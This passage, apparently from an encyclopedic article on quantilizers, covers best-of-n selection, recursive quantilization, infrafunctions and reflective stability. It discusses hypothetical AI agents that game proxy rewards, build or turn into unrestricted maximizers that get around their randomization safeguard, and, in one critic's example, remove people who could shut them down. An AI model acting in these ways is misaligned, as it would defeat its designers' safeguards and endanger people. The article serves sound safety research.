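Later experiments have mostly tested methods closely related to the quantilizer. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021), an agent learns from recorded data by imitating only the actions whose estimated value exceeds a chosen quantile. The quantiles range from 0.5 to 0.95, which corresponds to q from 0.5 down to 0.05. The filter works on each action separately, so departures from the recorded behaviour can compound over a long task, as Taylor described.

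For language models, the closest method to quantilization is best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n answers and a scoring program picks the best. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, described it as the naive way to quantilize with a generative model. An answer can be picked only if the model generates it, so its probability of being picked is at most n times its base probability, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

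Researchers have also softened best-of-n so that the best-scoring answer is the most likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a variant that draws the number of answers at random from a Poisson distribution. This variant has one setting to tune instead of two, and it comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between reward and Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

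*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies softened selection among 75 candidate actions to models that control robots. As the number of candidates grows, ordinary best-of-n increasingly favours actions whose scores are too high. Without any selection, the model completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Some softened settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

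Finding a good setting this way requires a measure of true performance, which a quantilizer's designers are assumed to lack. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from gaming their rewards over many steps, similarly criticizes quantilization because it is difficult to choose how far up the ranking to go and, as Taylor et al. had already said, to specify the right distribution.

### Quantilizing again and again

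The experiments above select once from a distribution that people supplied. Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) considers a system that would use quantilization to improve itself. Humans supply a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a way of scoring them, and a quantilizer draws a system from the top fraction. The systems drawn in one round supply both the safe distribution and the scoring for the next, and so on until another round changes nothing. Demski hoped this would let an AI keep refining its understanding of human feedback, but ended the post doubting that quantilizers were the right starting point.

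One objection is that risk can accumulate over repeated rounds of quantilizing. If the safe base distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round can raise it to as much as c/q. If the output then becomes the next base distribution, another round can divide by q again. For example, if c is one in a million and q is 0.01, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.0001 after one round, 0.01 after two and 1 after three, so three rounds are enough to remove the guarantee.

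The bound is a worst case, and Demski saw a possible way to avoid it. Each round might improve the scoring so much that the next could identify and avoid catastrophes that the previous one could only hedge against. The risk added by each round might then shrink fast enough to keep the total negligible. But Demski had no argument that the scoring would improve enough.

Random choice can also produce a system with poor values, which then helps to choose the next system, and nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects the error. Demski added that for every system with the intended values, there are many with different but equally coherent values that would reinforce themselves in the same way. If those systems are more common in the safe distribution than the good systems the quantilizer is meant to find, c is larger than q, and the bound is useless from the first round. The people who write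 the safe distribution would then have to do much of the work of excluding these systems themselves.

The first comment under the post proposed two repairs. One was to have the quantilizer sample only systems close to the current one, so that the designers would need to assume only that small random changes are rarely catastrophic. But "close" is hard to define. A system might give nearly the same answers as the current one and differ only in preferring that a later version reverse its values.

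The other repair would require every round to be an improvement, and would stop the process when it could not safely rule out the systems it already had. The commenter tentatively suggested that each new system should have half the chance of catastrophe of the one before. If the risk added in each round halved, the total would stay below twice that of the first round over any number of rounds. But each system's predecessors would judge its risk, and a single bad judgement could itself be catastrophic.

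### Rob Miles's video and the very top of the ranking

Quantilizers reached a wider public in 2020 through a YouTube video based on Taylor's paper by Rob Miles, a science communicator who specializes in AI safety. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, a written introduction, illustrates the human base distribution with the task of calculating as many digits of pi as possible within a year. A maximizer might take over another supercomputer to do this, but people rarely would, so a quantilizer is unlikely to.

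Newcomers often ask why the agent should not also discard the top of the ranking, where the most extreme actions are. AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, answers in *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* that this would probably help, given a sensible utility function and a good safe distribution, but that nobody can prove it without many extra assumptions. For that reason, neither Miles nor Taylor discussed it.

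Under Taylor's assumptions, trimming weakens the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards the top 1 percent of the base distribution and draws from the 9 percent below it. Each remaining action is now about 11 times as likely as under the base distribution, instead of 10 times, so the limit on hidden cost rises while expected proxy utility falls. Drawing from the band between 1 and 11 percent would bring the factor back to 10 but would still reduce expected proxy utility. Trimming doesn't hinder the adversary, which can attach the harm to any remaining action.

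As a comment on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* points out, Taylor's optimality result applies to designers who know nothing about the true cost except that its average under the base policy is bounded. People who want to trim the top also believe that the proxy is least reliable at its highest values. If they are right, trimming can be a large improvement. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, where the top-ranked action caused all the harm, discarding the top 1 percent would eliminate that harm.

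The question came up again on LessWrong in May 2023. One reply modeled the proxy as the true utility plus a random error that is occasionally very large. Designers who knew the distributions of the true utility and the error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, instead of drawing one at random. But the answer is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, especially that of the true utility.

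### An optimizer with a few bits of output

In November 2021, a LessWrong contributor argued that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimizer that can output only a limited number of bits. With q = 0.001, the limit is about 10 bits, because ten binary choices distinguish 1,024 options. More generally, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ should score as well as an optimizer limited to n bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits.

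The argument has two halves. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies, encoded so that a strategy n bits long makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of the total. A quantilizer that draws from about the top 2⁻ⁿ then does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy, because that strategy alone accounts for about that fraction. Conversely, take a fixed list of pseudo-random draws from the base distribution. About one draw in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one of these almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places. An optimizer can specify its position with about n bits, plus a constant for describing the list.

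The contributor therefore considered quantilizers a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found that unsatisfactory.

Commenters replied that how well a quantilizer works depends on the base distribution. Almost all random signals to a robot's motors would only make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random signals would need a tiny q to make coffee. If people instead steered the robot with a joystick and succeeded about half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 over their behaviour would do better than they do. It corresponds to an optimizer that supplies only 2 bits to a model of a human. Those bits select among things a person might do, which is a much tighter restriction than 2 bits of free output.

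The equivalence also concerns proxy scores and does not extend to the safety guarantee. A quantilizer draws at random each time, so no single action in its top fraction is certain to be chosen. But the optimizer in the proof always picks the same entry from a fixed list, so an adversary who knows the list can assign all the harm to that entry. Carey had found the same weakness in agents that combine imitation with maximizing.

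Even a small number of bits can multiply risk greatly, since each extra bit doubles 1/q. In a later note, Carey observed that a language model can be seen as a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. The guarantees are then very weak, because for a prompt with a one-in-a-billion probability (about 30 bits), the model could be a billion times as likely as the human base distribution to produce something harmful.

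A tight limit also doesn't help if the proxy overrates an output that is already easy to reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of about 0.31 before optimization. With one proxy, a method that could steer the outputs only within bounds raised the true reward to 0.603. A more flexible method raised it to about 0.666, but the true reward then fell to 0.398 as the method optimized harder, so the bounds gave some protection in this case. With another proxy, the bounded method lowered the true reward to about 0.042 while the proxy reward was 0.870, because the output that this proxy overrated was already easy to reach.

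## Whether a quantilizer would build or become a maximizer, 2017 to 2026

Armstrong's 2011 argument about satisficers raises two separate worries about quantilizers. A quantilizer might draw an action that builds a maximizer, with a probability that depends on how common such actions are in the base distribution. It might also have a reason to rewrite itself so that it no longer draws at random, depending on how it judges its own design.

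### Drawing an action that builds a maximizer

Let p be the total base probability of all actions that would build a maximizer or turn the agent into one. Suppose these actions rank above all others on the proxy, which is plausible because a capable maximizer would probably produce more proxy utility than the agent could through any other action. The quantilizer then takes one of them with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least q.

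| Base probability p | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | certain |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | certain | certain |

If people would take an action one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it one time in 10,000. If they would take it 2 percent of the time, it fills the whole top 1 percent, so the quantilizer always takes it. A satisficer has no such limit and could choose to build a maximizer every time, even if no human ever would. Arbital's claim that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to become a maximizer therefore holds if p, the probability that people would take the action, is far below q, but fails if p is as large as q.

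The risk that a quantilizer builds a maximizer depends heavily on whose behaviour the designers copy. Few accountants would ever build a powerful optimizer, but AI researchers do similar work as part of their jobs. The probabilities of rare plans also add up. For example, a thousand different ways of building a maximizer, each with a base probability of 1 in 100,000, give p = 0.01. Raising q would reduce the risk, but hard tasks need a small q.

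In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen conceded that a quantilizer that builds a successor or modifies itself might create a maximizer. Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to use attainable utility, alignment researcher Alex Turner's measure, to penalize policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer should. The penalty would change the ranking but not the base distribution. If it pushed every plan for a maximizer out of the top fraction, the quantilizer would never draw such a plan, whatever p was, but the measure of power would need to have no loopholes. The best-of-n experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't test this risk, because their models chose among written answers or robot movements, not successor agents.

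### A reason to stop randomizing

The other worry is that a quantilizer might turn itself into a maximizer. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), by Alex Appel (Diffractor on LessWrong), states that under an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. For example, an agent that tosses a coin between actions with expected utilities of 10 and 8 expects 9, so it would do better to always take the first. A quantilizer mixes the best action with many worse ones, so if it judged its own design by expected proxy utility, it would want to remove the randomness.

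A quantilizer that treats self-modification as one more action to quantilize over does not look for the best design, and its chance of rewriting itself is again at most p/q. The pressure to become a maximizer comes from any part of the agent that compares designs and picks the highest-scoring one.

Armstrong had described an exception in 2017, agents that maximize f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f rises over some of its range and falls over the rest. For example, an agent that can make either 0 or 10 paperclips might want its expected number of paperclips to be as close to 5 as possible. Its best choice is to toss a coin to decide between them. A maximizer would make 10 and a minimizer none, and both miss by 5, so the agent gains nothing by becoming either.

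This agent behaves as if it were planning for the worse of two utility functions, the number of paperclips minus 5 and 5 minus the number of paperclips. The lower of their two expected values is highest when the expected number of paperclips is exactly 5. An infrafunction extends this idea to larger sets of utility functions, and the agent picks the mixture of actions whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Appel proved that infrafunctions correspond exactly to concave ways of scoring mixtures, in which a mixture scores at least as well as the average of its parts.

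To get a quantilizer, the agent must believe only that its proxy differs from the true utility by at most ε on average under the base distribution. Suppose ε is 0.5 and there are 100 equally likely actions, ten of which score 10 on the proxy and the rest 0. If the agent always takes the same top action, that action's true utility could be 50 below its score, because an error of 50 on one action in 100 averages 0.5. The agent is then guaranteed a true utility of only 10 − 50 = −40. If it draws evenly from all ten top actions, the errors can lower its true utility by at most 5 on average, so it is guaranteed an average of 10 − 5 = 5.

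Taylor and Kosoy had already shown that quantilizing is the best reply to an adversary of this kind. Here, this also removes the incentive to stop randomizing, because each top action scores −40 on its own and only the mixture scores 5. However, the assumption is fairly strong, because it limits the average size of the errors in both directions. In Carey's analysis, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms, but here they can't, because both count toward the limit.

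Appel's new result was that the amount of randomness depends on what the agent believes about the errors. If ε limits the root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily, the adversary can lower the value of a single top action in the example by only 5. The agent then weights each action by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, which is more aggressive than quantilizing. If ε limits the largest error, no action can be wrong by more than 0.5, and the agent takes the best action that the base distribution allows. An agent that came to believe this about its proxy would be a maximizer in practice.

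### The stability theorem and its price

An agent that acts over time has to update its infrafunction as it makes observations. Appel found an update rule under which optimizing the updated infrafunction always does at least as well, judged from the start, as switching to any other goal. The agent therefore has no incentive to rewrite itself as a maximizer of some ordinary utility function.

The drawback is that the adjustment depends on what the agent would do in histories that never happened. Suppose a game begins with a coin toss, and the agent plans for the worse of two utility functions, V₁ and V₂. After tails, it will get 10 by V₁ and 0 by V₂. After heads, it can choose X, which is worth 10 by V₁ and 0 by V₂, or Y, which is worth 0 by V₁ and 10 by V₂.

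| Choice after heads | Expected V₁ over the whole game | Expected V₂ over the whole game | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X or Y with equal probability | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that considered only the heads branch would randomize between X and Y, because that guarantees 5 within the branch. But Y is better over the whole game, because tails would already have scored well on V₁. The agent can recognize this only if it keeps track of what it would have done after tails, much as the updateless agents in the debate over Sally's game choose a whole strategy before the toss. This could take a lot of computation in a complicated environment.

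The theorem also gives more assurance that the agent will keep its goal than that it will keep randomizing. After the coin lands heads, an agent with the correctly adjusted infrafunction chooses Y every time. It randomizes only when doing so still gives the best worst-case result.

### What the accuracy bound already assumes

The most detailed objection in the comments was that Appel had hidden most of the difficulty in the bound ε. The critic argued that, given this bound, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses one policy at the start is already stable, because any policy that builds an optimizer leading to low true utility must have a very low base probability for the bound to hold.

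Suppose a maximizer would do a million units of harm that the proxy leaves out, and ε is 1. Then p can be at most one in a million, and the quantilizer builds a maximizer with probability at most p/q, which is 0.0001 at q = 0.01. If p is instead 0.02, the average error is at least 20,000, and the agent is wrong to believe that it is at most 1. Infrafunctions explain why an agent with this belief would keep quantilizing, but they don't guarantee that the belief is true.

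The critic thought a tight bound would be hard to get. Simple probability distributions over policies don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from the rest, so there is always a region at the top of the ranking where policies that create optimizers have most of the probability. The agent also needs a way to choose its next few actions without first working out the consequences of every policy.

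Infrafunctions might help with both problems. The critic suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar states and policies, and assuming a worse worst case whenever a plan crosses one. An agent considering a particular successor could then work out that building it would lead to an unfamiliar and possibly very bad state. But an agent that judges whole histories this way has a reason to stop people from taking the world into unfamiliar states.

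Another commenter had imagined a narrower base distribution, such as the behaviour of people using a particular user interface. Humans are not quantilizers, so they never perform the action "stop being a quantilizer", and an agent that samples from their behaviour wouldn't either. The critic asked how anyone could know such a distribution was safe. Estimating its expected value would mean running it many times, which would include its most dangerous behaviour. The critic also feared that allowing only familiar behaviour would limit the agent's abilities too much.

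The person who defended using human behaviour as the base distribution admitted that designers would have only a trained approximation of it, and that people might still create successor agents. If people built quantilizers and plain optimizers equally often, the defender saw no reason why a quantilizer would favour building another quantilizer. It would be more likely to build a plain optimizer, because that would usually rank higher on the proxy. Human behaviour is therefore a better safeguard against self-modification than against building a new agent.

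### Different meanings of reflective stability

The disagreement was partly about what "stable" meant. Appel called an agent stable if it had no incentive to change its goal except to adjust properly to what it had seen. The critic had a more specific requirement, that an agent with a safeguard against Goodhart's law, such as randomization, should almost never follow a plan that gets around the safeguard, for example by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize. The other commenter took stability to mean not wanting to change one's own method of reasoning. By that definition, a person with an addiction is unstable, because they want something they would rather not want.

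The two commenters tested their definitions on causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and fills boxes with money accordingly. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects such a predictor would do better to change how it decides, so its reasoning is unstable. But the agent has no safeguard against Goodhart's law to get around, so the critic's definition hardly applies. The critic accepted that they were using the term more narrowly.

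A quantilizer can satisfy Appel's definition but not the critic's. If its bound is false and its base distribution is full of plans for building maximizers, it may build one even though it has no incentive to change its own goal. Arbital's requirement that a mild optimizer not treat building a hard optimizer as a mild solution is closer to the critic's definition. It is also more relevant to safety, since a maximizer is equally dangerous whether the agent builds it or becomes it.

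### Why the agent would stay uncertain

An agent that could learn exactly how its proxy goes wrong would have less reason to quantilize as it learned. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, concluded that an agent with ideal beliefs about the true utility would always do best by maximizing expected utility. Such an agent would expect high proxy scores to contain errors and would allow for them.

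*AISC team report* gives an example in which the size of the typical error varies at random from action to action. Very high scores then mostly come from actions with large errors, and the expected true value of those actions falls back toward the average for all actions. An agent that knew this would prefer actions with modest scores. But real agents have to estimate their beliefs, and an agent that maximizes using a flawed estimate is subject to Goodhart's law again. The team doubted that adding beliefs about those flaws would help, because the new beliefs could be flawed too. Their experiments on soft optimization, another name for mild optimization, were still under way when they wrote the report.

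Gillen, a member of that team, had proposed measuring the proxy's reliability and using the result to set q. The agent has a fixed probability distribution over possible utility functions, perhaps learned from human demonstrations with labelled outcomes. Designers use examples held out of training to test how well this distribution predicts the true utility of ordinary policies. The test gives an upper limit on the distribution's average error, which Gillen measured as the negative logarithm of the probability density that the distribution assigns to the true value.

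Gillen adds a constant to keep this error from being negative, which lets it serve as the hidden cost in Taylor's 1/q bound. The agent plans for the worst utility function that satisfies the bound. A more reliable proxy lets it optimize harder. The best choice is often a quantilizer, but if the estimates at the top of the ranking are too noisy, the agent cuts off the top as well, as newcomers to quantilizers often suggest.

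Held-out examples help little with very rare actions, though. A sample of 10,000 demonstrations has only about a 1 percent chance of containing a plan with a base probability of one in a million. At q = 0.0001, the quantilizer could take that plan 1 percent of the time. The sample would probably look reassuring even if the plan were to build a maximizer.

One commenter noted that almost any way of restraining an agent is the best reply to some adversary, so the important question is whether that adversary resembles the errors designers actually face. Gillen agreed, and considered the main contribution to be a bound that designers could measure instead of guess. Another commenter worried that the agent might become certain it had found the true human utility function. Gillen replied that the distribution over utilities stays fixed throughout deployment. This keeps the agent mild but also prevents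 it from learning more about its goal. Most of these writings, up to mid 2023, do not represent Gillen's later views on how difficult alignment is, as Gillen has since written.

### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, avoids utility functions. Its agents have an aspiration, such as making the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, whereas a satisficer could still maximize. The project assumes that designers write the decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training.

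The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, it can meet any target between the two. A crude method is to choose once, at random, between maximizing and minimizing, with the odds set so that the expected total equals the target. The project rejects this method as catastrophic, because an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

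Armstrong's 2017 agent has the same weakness. It has no reason to become a maximizer with certainty, but it could toss a coin, then build a maximizer on heads or a minimizer on tails. The expected number of paperclips would still be 5.

SatisfIA's algorithm makes smaller compromises at each step. It picks one action that would yield at most the target and one that would yield at least the target, and randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. It then sets a new target for the next state. In the project's shopping example, an agent can buy three apples or six. If its target is four, it buys three with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3.

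Many different policies can meet the same target, and the project's members want to use that freedom to choose safer ones, for instance by limiting how much the agent changes its environment or how much power it has to do so. They don't think randomness alone is enough, because unsafe ways of meeting a goal might not be rare. A critic of the approach added that even a limited goal can lead to conflict, since an AI with a goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still remove people who could shut it down. The project's members replied that such a system should reject tasks that interfere with other people's goals, which requires more than replacing maximizing with aspirations.

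### Acting like a maximizer through ordinary moves

A quantilizer might also get a maximizer's results without building one. In a discussion of one of Kosoy's later proposals, a commenter gave the example of chess. Computers play so much better than people that many of the moves both rate as good may be ones people approve of for the wrong reasons. The commenter then imagined an AI with the goal of turning off the stars. Even if people forbade every action that looked frightening, the AI could choose among ordinary-looking actions by how well they served that goal.

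Kosoy replied that if people would very rarely decide to turn off the stars, a quantilizer would rarely do so either. That is true if the agent quantilizes once over whole plans, but not if it quantilizes each move separately, because the factors of 1/q then multiply.

Kosoy's proposal repeats quantilization over short intervals, but it scores each interval by how the user evaluates the position at the end, and the AI has no long-term goal of its own. The commenter accepted that this answered the objection but noted that it relies heavily on the user's evaluations. In chess, Kosoy expected such an AI to play much better than its user but worse than an unrestricted program. It might therefore be unable to compete with an unaligned AI, though Kosoy thought its performance might be good enough.
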